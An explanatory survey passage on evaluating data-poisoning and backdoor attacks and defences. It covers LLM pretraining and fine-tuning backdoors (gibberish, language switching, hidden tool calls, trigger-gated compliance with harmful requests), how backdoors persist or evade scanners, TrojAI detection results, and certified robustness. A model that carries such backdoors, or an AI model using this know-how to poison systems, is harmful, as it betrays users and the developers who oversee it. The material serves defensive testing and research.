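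Small details of the trigger also affect an attack's success rate. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the clean-label backdoor's patch with one from a different attack, its success rate fell from 86% to 2%. Triggerless attacks were sensitive to changes in the target photograph. Flipping it left to right, which a tester might do to imitate a second photograph of the same object, cut feature collision's success rate from 92% to 7%.

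The attackers in these experiments had mostly prepared their poison for a different setup, so the results may overstate how well modern training methods resist poisoning. An attacker who knows that the victim uses augmentation can allow for it. A later attack, *Witches' Brew*, succeeded in 45% of trials against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with standard methods and 500 poisoned images in its training data, while feature collision and convex polytope never succeeded. The same poison succeeded in only 8% of trials on another common network, VGG11. As with evasion, a low ASR may only mean that the attack didn't suit the target, so the tester should prepare the poison for the exact procedure under test. A guarantee against every possible set of poisoned examples requires a certificate.

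Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested the usual practice of stating the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. They held the budget at 1% and increased the size of the dataset.

| Poisoned images | Training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% |

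Convex polytope is by far the strongest attack at the top of the table but the weakest at the bottom. A reader can therefore learn very little from "1% poisoned" without knowing the number of images.

Later benchmarks have found similar trouble in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by sending updates, rather than their data, to a server. Dao and colleagues built a common test for 14 attacks and 17 defences, because papers differed in the number of attackers, how often they took part, and whether they shared the same data. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that many of the usual assumptions exaggerate the danger. Some papers place a fixed number of attackers in every round of training. If a server instead picks 10 of 100 devices at random each round, an attacker would have to control about 71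 of them to have a 99% chance of getting at least four places in a round. Under more realistic conditions, several attacks that had looked reliable became unstable or visibly harmed the model's ordinary accuracy. Chen and colleagues also advise against reporting only the ASR after the last round, since it can rise and fall during training.

### 250 documents in a language model's training text

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, language models learn from a large collection of text, much of it from the public web. For years researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text to poison a model. This would make larger models safer, because they are trained on more text, and 0.1% of a larger collection is more text to plant.

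Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining 72 models. They trained four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much, for eight setups in total. They trained each setup with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number.

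The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. It worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. This is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the same number of documents worked even when their share of the training text was more than 20 times smaller.

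The experiment doesn't show that the number required is exactly constant. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250, so the true threshold could be 110 at one size and 240 at another. That variation would still be much smaller than a twentyfold increase.

To detect gibberish automatically, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p_i)

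Here n is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability of token i given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Each model continued 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and the test compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. An increase of 50 counted as a successful attack, and by the end of training the increase was above 200.

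Measuring perplexity requires no judge and works at any point during pretraining, even before the model can follow instructions. It can detect backdoors that produce gibberish, but few others. For example, a backdoor that made a model recommend a fraudulent website in fluent English would barely change the perplexity.

The test compares the same model with and without the trigger, so it doesn't directly show how a clean model would respond to an odd string at the end of a passage. The models with 100 poisoned documents in their training data provide partial evidence. They had also seen the string but didn't break down, so the string alone can't explain the result.

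Perplexity can also measure general damage, as accuracy does for a classifier. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) divides the poisoned model's perplexity on ordinary text by that of a matching clean model, then subtracts one. If the clean model's perplexity is 12.0 and the poisoned model's is 12.6, the damage is 5%. The effect changes with the amount of training, so both models should be at the same stage of training.

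### Cheaper tests

Few testers can pretrain even one such model. Hu and colleagues trained each 4-billion-parameter model for four and a half days on 16 GPUs, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. A test with one clean model and three poison counts, repeated with three seeds, would require 12 models and more than 20,000 GPU-hours.

One cheaper method is to start from a saved copy of a partly trained model, called a checkpoint. Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published many checkpoints along with everything needed to resume training. They took the version with 6.9 billion parameters halfway through its training and continued for a few hundred steps with poison mixed in. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German, and they took three measurements:

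- Attack success rate is the share of triggered texts on which the model switches to German.
- Clean accuracy is the share of texts without a trigger on which it stays in English.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of texts with a similar but different phrase on which it stays in English.

Near-trigger accuracy, the last of these measures, shows how precisely the model has learned the trigger. If any unfamiliar phrase activates the backdoor, users will discover it by accident. A tester who used only the first two measures could mistake such a backdoor for a well-hidden one. In one experiment, near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat after the poisoning, then recovered quickly during further training on clean data. The backdoor itself faded slowly, so for a while it was harder to notice.

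The checkpoint tests again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. However, when poison made up more of each training batch, the attack required more poisoned examples in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and a dense batch uses up many examples in one update. A script that packs all the poison into a few batches to save time may therefore overestimate how many examples an attacker needs.

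Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a finished model, is cheaper still. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, with up to 100,000 examples and five runs per setting. They fitted this formula to the results:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. For an ASR of 80%, it gives about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. The share falls from 3% to 0.034%, while the count hardly changes. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so it is safer as a summary of their data than as a forecast.

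"Near-constant" applies to the amount of clean data, with everything else held fixed. Between different tests, the number varies a lot:

| Backdoor | Model and training | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 600 million to 13 billion parameters, pretraining | between 100 and 250 documents |
| Switch to German | GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning | 50 to 90, for an ASR above 80% |
| Hidden tool calls | Qwen3 4B, fine-tuning | at least 750, usually 1,000 or more, for 90% |
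| Backdoor in an adapter | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, fine-tuning | 23, for 90% |
| The same backdoor | Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuning | 15 or fewer |

The last two rows come from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026). An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train instead of the whole model. *SilentCall*, the source of the third row, supports Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share of the training data. Fewer than 750 poisoned examples never installed the backdoor, and 750 could fail even when they were nearly half the data. Clean examples taught the model to misbehave only when the trigger was present. With too few clean examples, it also misbehaved without the trigger and was easy to catch.

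Training settings can change the number of poisoned examples an attack needs as much as the type of backdoor does. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo sixteenfold, so that each example changed the model more, the number needed for an attack success rate above 80% fell from 90 to 20. A team therefore can't assume its own model is safe below 250 poisoned examples, or below any other figure in the table.

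Testing a model with one backdoor doesn't show how sensitive it is to others. In *ToxScreen*, a backdoor that causes wrong classifications had a success rate of nearly 100% on some models but only 2% to 15% on Llama 3.1 8B. Yet that model was the easiest to backdoor into complying with harmful requests. A test should use the behaviour the team is worried about, even if another would be easier to score.

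### Whether the backdoor survives later training

An attack success rate (ASR) measured just after poisoned training may not last. Souly and colleagues continued to train their backdoored Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the ASR gradually fell. Models that all started near 100% lost the backdoor at different speeds, depending on how the poison had been mixed in. One model's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so even two measurements of each model can wrongly rank how persistent their backdoors are.

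In fine-tuning, the position of the poisoned examples also mattered. When they all came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the ASR close to zero. When they came last, the attack worked well with 100 or more poisoned examples and a constant learning rate, but it hardly worked if the learning rate shrank towards zero during training, as it does in many real training runs. Shuffling the poisoned examples through the data is the sensible default, because an outsider rarely controls the order.

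After pretraining, developers also train language models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues imitated this with German questions answered in English. A hundred such examples reduced the ASR on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 reduced it to nearly zero on Pythia. The test favoured the defence because the examples opposed the backdoor's exact behaviour, which a real developer wouldn't know. Souly and colleagues left open whether a pretraining backdoor would survive realistic later training, and whether implanting more complex behaviour would take more poisoned data.

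After pretraining, Hu and colleagues put each of their agent models through three stages of clean training: example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then practice on command-line tasks. The largest model's average attack success rate was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three stages, so the later training barely weakened the attack. Clean models never produced the attacker's command, with or without the trigger, so the baseline was zero.

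Before those stages, tests often missed the same backdoor. Right after pretraining, the ASR of the three largest models ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%, apparently because they had not yet learned the format of a conversation. With some random seeds, a tester who stopped there would have passed a model that later obeyed the trigger on more than 80% of prompts. The script should measure the ASR after every stage, and testers should base their conclusion on the version that people will use.

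These models were trained on about 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), compared with 420,000 for the models with 250 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents, the ASR was zero in all five runs. This is consistent with the earlier result, because getting a model to run a particular command after three more stages of training is much harder than getting it to produce gibberish straight after pretraining. But each of the five runs had a different setup and a single seed, so they are weak evidence that 250 documents are harmless.

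The runs in between are hard to interpret. With a trigger made of rare characters and 50,000 poisoned documents, the ASR was 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model. If only the number of poisoned documents mattered, the two rates should have been similar. If larger models were more vulnerable, as in the main experiment, the larger model's rate should have been higher. It might have been lower because the larger model had seen more clean text. The difference could also be due to chance, since the ASR for the same trigger in the main experiment ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across three seeds of the larger model.

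Larger models don't always retain more of the poison's effect after further training. In the propaganda experiment, about 40% of the effect remained after instruction training in the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. That poison had no trigger and only shifted a preference between two names. Ordinary training examples may correct a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger they never contain, but neither study tested that explanation.

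## Scanning a finished model for a backdoor

Someone who downloads a model or buys one from a contractor often gets little more than the weights. Without the training data and procedure, they can't run a retraining test, and a well-hidden backdoor barely affects accuracy on clean inputs. They can still examine the model itself, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main ways to do this. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that activates a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the weights without running the model. Researchers studied both methods in TrojAI, a programme that started in 2020 at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

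### Reconstructing the trigger

A backdoor makes it easier to change images so that the model assigns them to the attacker's target class. Getting a clean classifier to label pictures of cats, ships and lorries all as aeroplanes usually takes a large change to the pictures. If the attacker has trained the classifier to respond to a small white square as the trigger, changing a few pixels is enough. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a scanner that looks for this difference. The scanner needs the model's weights and some correctly labelled clean images.

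The scanner treats each class in turn as the possible target, t. It looks for a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which has a value from 0 to 1 for every pixel and controls how much of the pattern covers the original image x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Gradient descent adjusts the pattern and the mask to minimise

L(x′, t) + λ · Σ m

over the clean images. L is the cross-entropy loss with t as the correct class, so the first part is small when the model assigns the altered images to t. The second part is the size of the mask, Σ m, multiplied by a weight λ. Without it, the search could simply paste a whole aeroplane over every picture. The scanner adjusts λ as it goes, so that the pattern still sends more than 99% of the images to t. The procedure resembles a minimum-norm attack, except that one pattern has to work on every image.

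The scanner then checks whether any class has an unusually small mask. Suppose a model has seven classes, with masks of size 12, 50, 55, 60, 62, 66 and 75. The median is 60. The distances from it are 48, 10, 5, 0, 2, 6 and 15, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 6. Each class gets an anomaly index:

Anomaly index = |mask size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

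The smallest mask has an index of 48/8.9, or 5.4. The scanner flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, so it flags only this class. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same class would have an index only just over 2, because the outlier distorts both.

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. If they were, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall below the cut-off by chance. That rate is tolerable with seven classes, but it would produce about 29 false flags in a model that recognises 1,283 faces.

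Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and a clean version of each. Every backdoored model had a class with an index above 3, and no clean model had one above 2, so false flags were rarer than the normal distribution predicts. But in the backdoored version of the 1,283-face model, the scanner flagged 23 clean classes as well as the right one.

The scanner reconstructs the smallest pattern that works, which may not be the one the attacker plans to use. For a 16-pixel square on handwritten digits, it found a pattern of size 12 in the same place. For a square covering 3,481 pixels of a face photograph, it found a pattern of size 311 in a different place.

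A full scan of the model that recognizes 1,283 faces took 5.2 hours on one GPU, and some larger models needed up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues reduced the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping every search early, then finishing only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and a random sample of the others.

### Triggers that the search misses

Neural Cleanse assumes the trigger is small. On traffic sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, it stopped working once the square trigger was larger than 14 by 14, because the mask for the target class was about as big as the masks for the other classes. It also assumes most classes are clean. When more than 8 of the 43 sign classes had backdoors, a small mask was no longer unusual enough to flag reliably, although the search still reconstructed each trigger correctly.

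The attacker can also make the trigger work only on images of one class. The scanner then has to search every pair of source and target classes, which for 43 sign classes means 1,806 searches instead of 43. If the attacker plants nine triggers for the same target, one run finds only one of them. Missing the other eight matters more for repairing the model than for deciding whether to reject it.

Some triggers aren't patches. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier methods look for a fixed pattern in the image and so miss triggers such as a change of photographic style. A style filter changes every pixel, and does so differently in each image, so no single small patch can reproduce it. They therefore searched the network's internal features as well.

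*Pick your Poison* reports that Neural Cleanse can get stuck partway through its search and miss even an ordinary patch, the kind of trigger it was designed to find. Attackers can make this more likely. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, a way of training a backdoor so that gradients no longer lead a search to the trigger. It bypassed gradient-based scanners without weakening the backdoor. As with gradient masking in an evasion test, a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

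Text requires a different search because a word can't be altered slightly. Scanners for text classifiers instead insert a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary and use gradients to adjust the weights. The weights are spread over many words at first, and the scanner gradually forces them towards a single word. One of these scanners, PICCOLO, scored about 0.9 across 3,839 models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

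### Comparing weights with reference models

Weight analysis uses a simple classifier to detect backdoors from a model's weights. The tester collects clean and backdoored reference models and computes statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. The tester then trains the classifier on these statistics and applies it to the suspect model.

A scan that relies on reference models can be very quick. One team in TrojAI evaluated a whole round of malware classifiers in about ten minutes. The scan requires no clean inputs and makes no assumption about the trigger's shape. But the tester needs suitable reference models, and training a few hundred of them could easily take more time than the scan saves. The scan gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor, and it doesn't reconstruct the trigger for the tester to examine.

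Reference models help most when they share a starting point with the suspect model. If someone fine-tuned a well-known public model, the tester can subtract the original weights and study only what changed. When developers train from scratch, two models can do the same job with their neurons stored in a different order, so comparing weights position by position is nearly meaningless. Sorting the weights in each layer by size before comparing them can help. Reese and colleagues report that sorting raised the score for one set of handwritten-digit models from 0.54 to 0.87. For a set of fine-tuned image models, whose weight positions carried information, it lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.80.

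A rougher check, which doesn't require reference models, is to add up the last layer's weights for each class and look for an outlier, much as Neural Cleanse does with masks. A backdoored network may have unusually large positive weights for the target class, because these help send any image with the trigger to that class. Reference models are still useful for choosing the cut-off, since the normal variation in these sums depends on the network's design.

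Large models are harder to scan this way because a backdoor can more easily be spread across many tiny changes. Large models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more reference models to learn from.

### How TrojAI tested the scanners

For TrojAI, the test teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from small malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters. In each round, the organisers published some models for research teams to work with and kept the rest hidden. The research teams submitted their scanners as software packages, and NIST ran them on the hidden models without a network connection. Researchers could not examine the hidden models by hand, because that would have tested their own skill as much as their software.

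Each scanner gave the probability that a model had a backdoor. At first, the organisers scored these probabilities with cross-entropy, where a lower score is better. A scanner that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. Answering 0.9 for a clean model scores 2.30 on that model, and the penalty grows without limit as a wrong answer gets closer to 0 or 1. Teams learned to avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving detection.

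The organisers later switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. It is a fairer way to compare scanners, but less informative for someone with a single model to check. A scanner that gave every backdoored model 0.3 and every clean one 0.2 would have a perfect AUC but flag nothing at a cut-off of 0.5.

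The table shows the best AUC from trigger inversion in nine rounds. The last column shows results from one team's weight analysis, which Reese and colleagues report only for some later rounds.

| Models scanned | Date of round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.93 | – |
| Text sentiment classifiers | March 2021 | 0.95 | – |
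| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 | – |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Agents in a simulated world | July 2023 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Android malware classifiers | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 | – |

Most of these scores are good, but different rounds often needed different scanners. Reese and colleagues conclude that techniques that work on images often fail on language, and that teams had to do significant work to move from one to the other. Even different image tasks could require large changes. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours for each object detector, because these models check for many objects in many places at once. The time limit was 10 minutes, so the winning team in the February 2023 round had to design a new search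 that took a few minutes.

NIST also checked whether scanners had been fitted too closely to the models their developers had seen. It ran scanners from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. One team's December 2020 scanners did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. Another team's scanners generalised better with each round, and some of its February 2021 submissions did well on models from August 2020. Earlier in that round, three of its submissions had scored very well on the published models but poorly on the hidden ones. A buyer who sees a high score for a scanner should therefore ask whether its developers had access to the test models, and how closely those models resemble the buyer's own.

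### Clean models with natural backdoors

A clean model can still learn shortcuts from its training data. If nearly all its training pictures of cows include grass, it may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans and give the example of a model that sorts aerial photographs. If schools in its training data often have football pitches and military bases rarely do, someone could disguise a base as a school by building a pitch.

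Trigger inversion can find these shortcuts and report them as backdoors. *Pick your Poison* describes a case in which Neural Cleanse found a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the trigger it reconstructed for the aeroplane class looked like an aeroplane. The paper's own detector compares how well the pattern works before and after an attempt to repair the model. Another method, Ex-Ray, treats a trigger as natural if it merely swaps the features that normally distinguish two classes, such as one person's nose for another's. Its developers report that this improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

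The TrojAI test teams measured how strong natural triggers could be in traffic-sign classifiers. They optimised patches to fool clean and backdoored models, and each patch had to work on only one class of sign. A patch of 48 by 48 pixels in the corner, about 3.5% of the image, had a high success rate on both kinds of model, probably because the models treated it as the main sign. Patches on the sign itself, which were as small as the planted triggers, succeeded less often. After the testers excluded patches that had rediscovered a planted trigger, none of the remaining small patches succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers nearly always worked.

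That gap makes it possible to tell the two apart, at least for small triggers. It may be narrower in ordinary models, because the test teams had used adversarial training to make their models more resistant to small changes, partly so that scanners wouldn't confuse adversarial examples with backdoors. But the clean models that scanners most often misjudged tended to be those with the strongest adversarial training, so it's unclear whether false alarms would be more or less common in ordinary models.

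The buyer may not care whether somebody planted the weakness, because a sticker that fools the model 70% of the time is dangerous even if the model is clean. The distinction matters when the buyer has to decide whether to accuse the supplier.

### Language models

The perfect score on language models in April 2024 came from a round with only 12 hidden models. If half had backdoors, random scores would rank them perfectly once in 924 tries, so the result was very unlikely to be luck. But 12 models are too few to estimate well how often the scanners would fail on others. A scanner that misses one backdoor in five would still catch all six about a quarter of the time.

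One of the winning scanners, BAIT, looks for the text that the backdoor makes the model produce, rather than for the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer "Click this link for more information" whenever a certain phrase appears. The training also teaches the model that each word of this sentence follows the one before it. If the tester adds "Click" after an ordinary prompt, without the trigger, the model is likely to continue with the rest. BAIT tries every word or word piece in the vocabulary as the first word, over many harmless prompts, and flags the model if one leads to a whole sentence with consistently high probability.

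This makes the search feasible, because a vocabulary is far smaller than the set of possible trigger phrases. BAIT was tested on 125 language models, including three from OpenAI that were accessible only through the company's fine-tuning service. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task. Some of the backdoors needed two triggers at once, one in the developer's instructions and one in the user's message, which would make searching for the trigger itself much harder.

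BAIT depends on the backdoor having a fixed output, so it should be able to find a planted advertisement, a malicious link or a particular destructive command. There is no fixed output to find if the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests, write subtly insecure code or produce random gibberish, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A clean result is therefore little evidence that a model has no backdoor of this kind.

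A later TrojAI round, in October 2024, used models trained to follow instructions, with 136 hidden models and only 11 published ones. Teams' scanners scored below 0.6 on AUC and above 1.0 on cross-entropy, a worse cross-entropy than answering 0.5 every time would give. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection obsolete for them, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. In one experiment they describe, researchers edited a model's weights so that a topic, such as computer science, acted as the trigger, which meant no single phrase would reveal the backdoor.

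"Obsolete" seems too strong for backdoors with a fixed output, given the April 2024 results. For the rest, the later scores support the pessimism.

### What published scores leave out

Most backdoor defences have been through easier tests than TrojAI's. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defences, which included scanners and methods that clean the data or repair the model. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST (the standard set of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used the much larger ImageNet. Hardly any tried an adaptive attack, and few reported how much time or memory the defence needed.

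Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks, four network designs and three datasets of increasing difficulty. A defence could do well in one setting and badly in another, and results on the easy datasets didn't carry over to realistic ones. They also found that papers often report too little about what a defence does to a model with no backdoor. For a scanner, this leaves out the false-alarm rate, which matters most when backdoors are rare.

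Suppose 1% of the models on a public website have backdoors, and a scanner catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct. In a test like TrojAI's, where half the models have backdoors, 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. An alarm still raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 15%, which is enough to justify further investigation but not to accuse anyone.

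For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a scanner would have to check about 300 clean models without a false alarm. Most TrojAI rounds had fewer than that in their hidden test sets.

A second scanner can help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, a model that both flagged would have a 77% chance of having a backdoor. Two versions of trigger inversion probably wouldn't be independent, since the same natural shortcut could fool both. A better combination is to run weight analysis first and then trigger inversion only on the models it flags, which saves computing time because trigger inversion is slower.

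A buyer who can't replace a flagged model may try to repair it. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack success rate it removed by the share of ordinary performance it kept. For example, cutting a trigger's success from 100% to 20% while lowering accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The best score on a late-2024 leaderboard for language models was 0.52. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved, so a repaired model needs another scan, which has the same chance as the first of missing whatever remains.

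## Guarantees that hold against every attack in a defined class

The hand calculation for the malware detector gave a certificate, a proof that no attack with an ℓ∞ budget below 0.7/3 can make the detector classify the malicious program as harmless. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the chosen budget.

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose a script proves that a model is robust on 350 of 1,000 test images and finds that it misclassifies 550 others, either unmodified or under attack. The remaining 100 are undecided. The model may be robust on them even though the script can't prove it, or the attacks may have missed a change that fools the model. True robust accuracy is therefore between 35% and 45%, and only a better attack or a better proof can narrow the range.

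### Randomised smoothing

Proofs about a large neural network are hard because a change to the input can affect the output in so many ways. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the problem by wrapping the network in a new classifier that is easier to reason about. It works in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. The noise for every pixel value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
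2. Let the original network classify each copy. The class with the most votes wins.
3. Use the vote count to calculate p, a lower bound on the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning class.
4. If p is above one half, certify that the answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a value must be to exceed a share p of a normal distribution. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16.

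The proof works because changing the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. If the change is small compared with the noise, the old and new distributions of copies overlap a lot, so the vote can't shift far. Cohen and colleagues showed that after a change of length d, the winner's probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the example, this is 91% after a change of 0.5, 63% after 1.0, and 50% at 1.16, where the guarantee ends. They also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the network.

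A script should choose the winning class with one batch of copies and count its votes on a fresh batch. Reusing the first batch would overestimate p for a class that won partly by luck. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies for the first batch and 100,000 for the second, and their bound on p held with 99.9% confidence. In a test of 10,000 images, sampling error could therefore make up to about ten certificates wrong.

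The number of votes also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the script's lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/n).

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.966 | 1.8σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.3σ |

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses 10,000 votes and σ = 0.25, so it can't certify a radius above 0.8. That is enough for its test at a radius of 0.25, which needs a p of only 0.84. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* uses 200 votes, and its measured robustness exceeds its certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap to the small number of votes, but some of it probably comes from transferring the attack from a substitute model and from using different denominators for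 the two figures.

This ceiling provides a quick check on published results. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, which is plausible. It also reports 8.52% at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. That radius is eight standard deviations, and certifying it with ordinary smoothing would take about 10¹⁶ unanimous votes. The paper's method adds other components to the noise, so the ordinary formula may not apply, but the basis for the larger radius is worth checking.

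More noise raises the ceiling but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images to reduce this problem, and got these results on ImageNet:

| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers an attacker who changes 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the 255-step scale. These certificates are hard to compare with the usual ℓ∞ tests. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change with an ℓ2 length of up to √3072 × 8/255, or 1.74. A certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ attacker only up to about 2.3/255.

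The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, which may have no robustness at all. To keep the guarantee in service, a company has to run the vote on every input, though with far fewer copies than certification needs. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, each prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. The classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also make it abstain more often with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius, which matters if an abstention causes harm.

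### Bound propagation and exact verification

Verifiers are programs that try to prove facts about the network itself, without adding noise. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which calculates lower and upper bounds on each number in the network, one layer at a time.

Suppose the malware detector had two layers. The first computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − 2x₂, and the second adds them, so the score is still 2x₁ − x₂. With a budget of 0.2, x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.8, and x₂ is between 0.3 and 0.7. The lowest possible a is 0.7 and the lowest possible b is −1.0, so the method can prove only that the score is at least −0.3, although the true minimum is 0.1. The bound is too low because a is lowest when x₂ is 0.3 and b is lowest when x₂ is 0.7, and x₂ can't have both values at once.

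Linear bound propagation tracks how a and b depend on the inputs, so it would find the true minimum here. In a real network, it has to approximate steps such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the errors add up over many layers.

An exact, or complete, verifier splits the problem into cases until it can settle each one. Dividing the range of x₂ into eight equal parts and applying intervals to each gives a score of at least 0.05 for every part, which proves that the detector is robust at 0.2. In larger networks, verifiers often split on whether the input to a ReLU is positive or negative. This approach, called branch and bound, eventually gives an answer, but the number of cases can double with every split. The exact problem is NP-hard (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*), so there is probably no method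 that is fast on every network.

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, won. Vibecheck, a "vibe-coded" tool, came a close second.

One benchmark used networks that researchers had trained to be easy to verify. Before the competition, they ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Since the tool is exact, adding the undecided images to the certified ones gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. The last column shows the resulting range for the four CIFAR-10 networks.

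| Network and ℓ∞ budget | Clean | Certified | Undecided | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| Standard, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |

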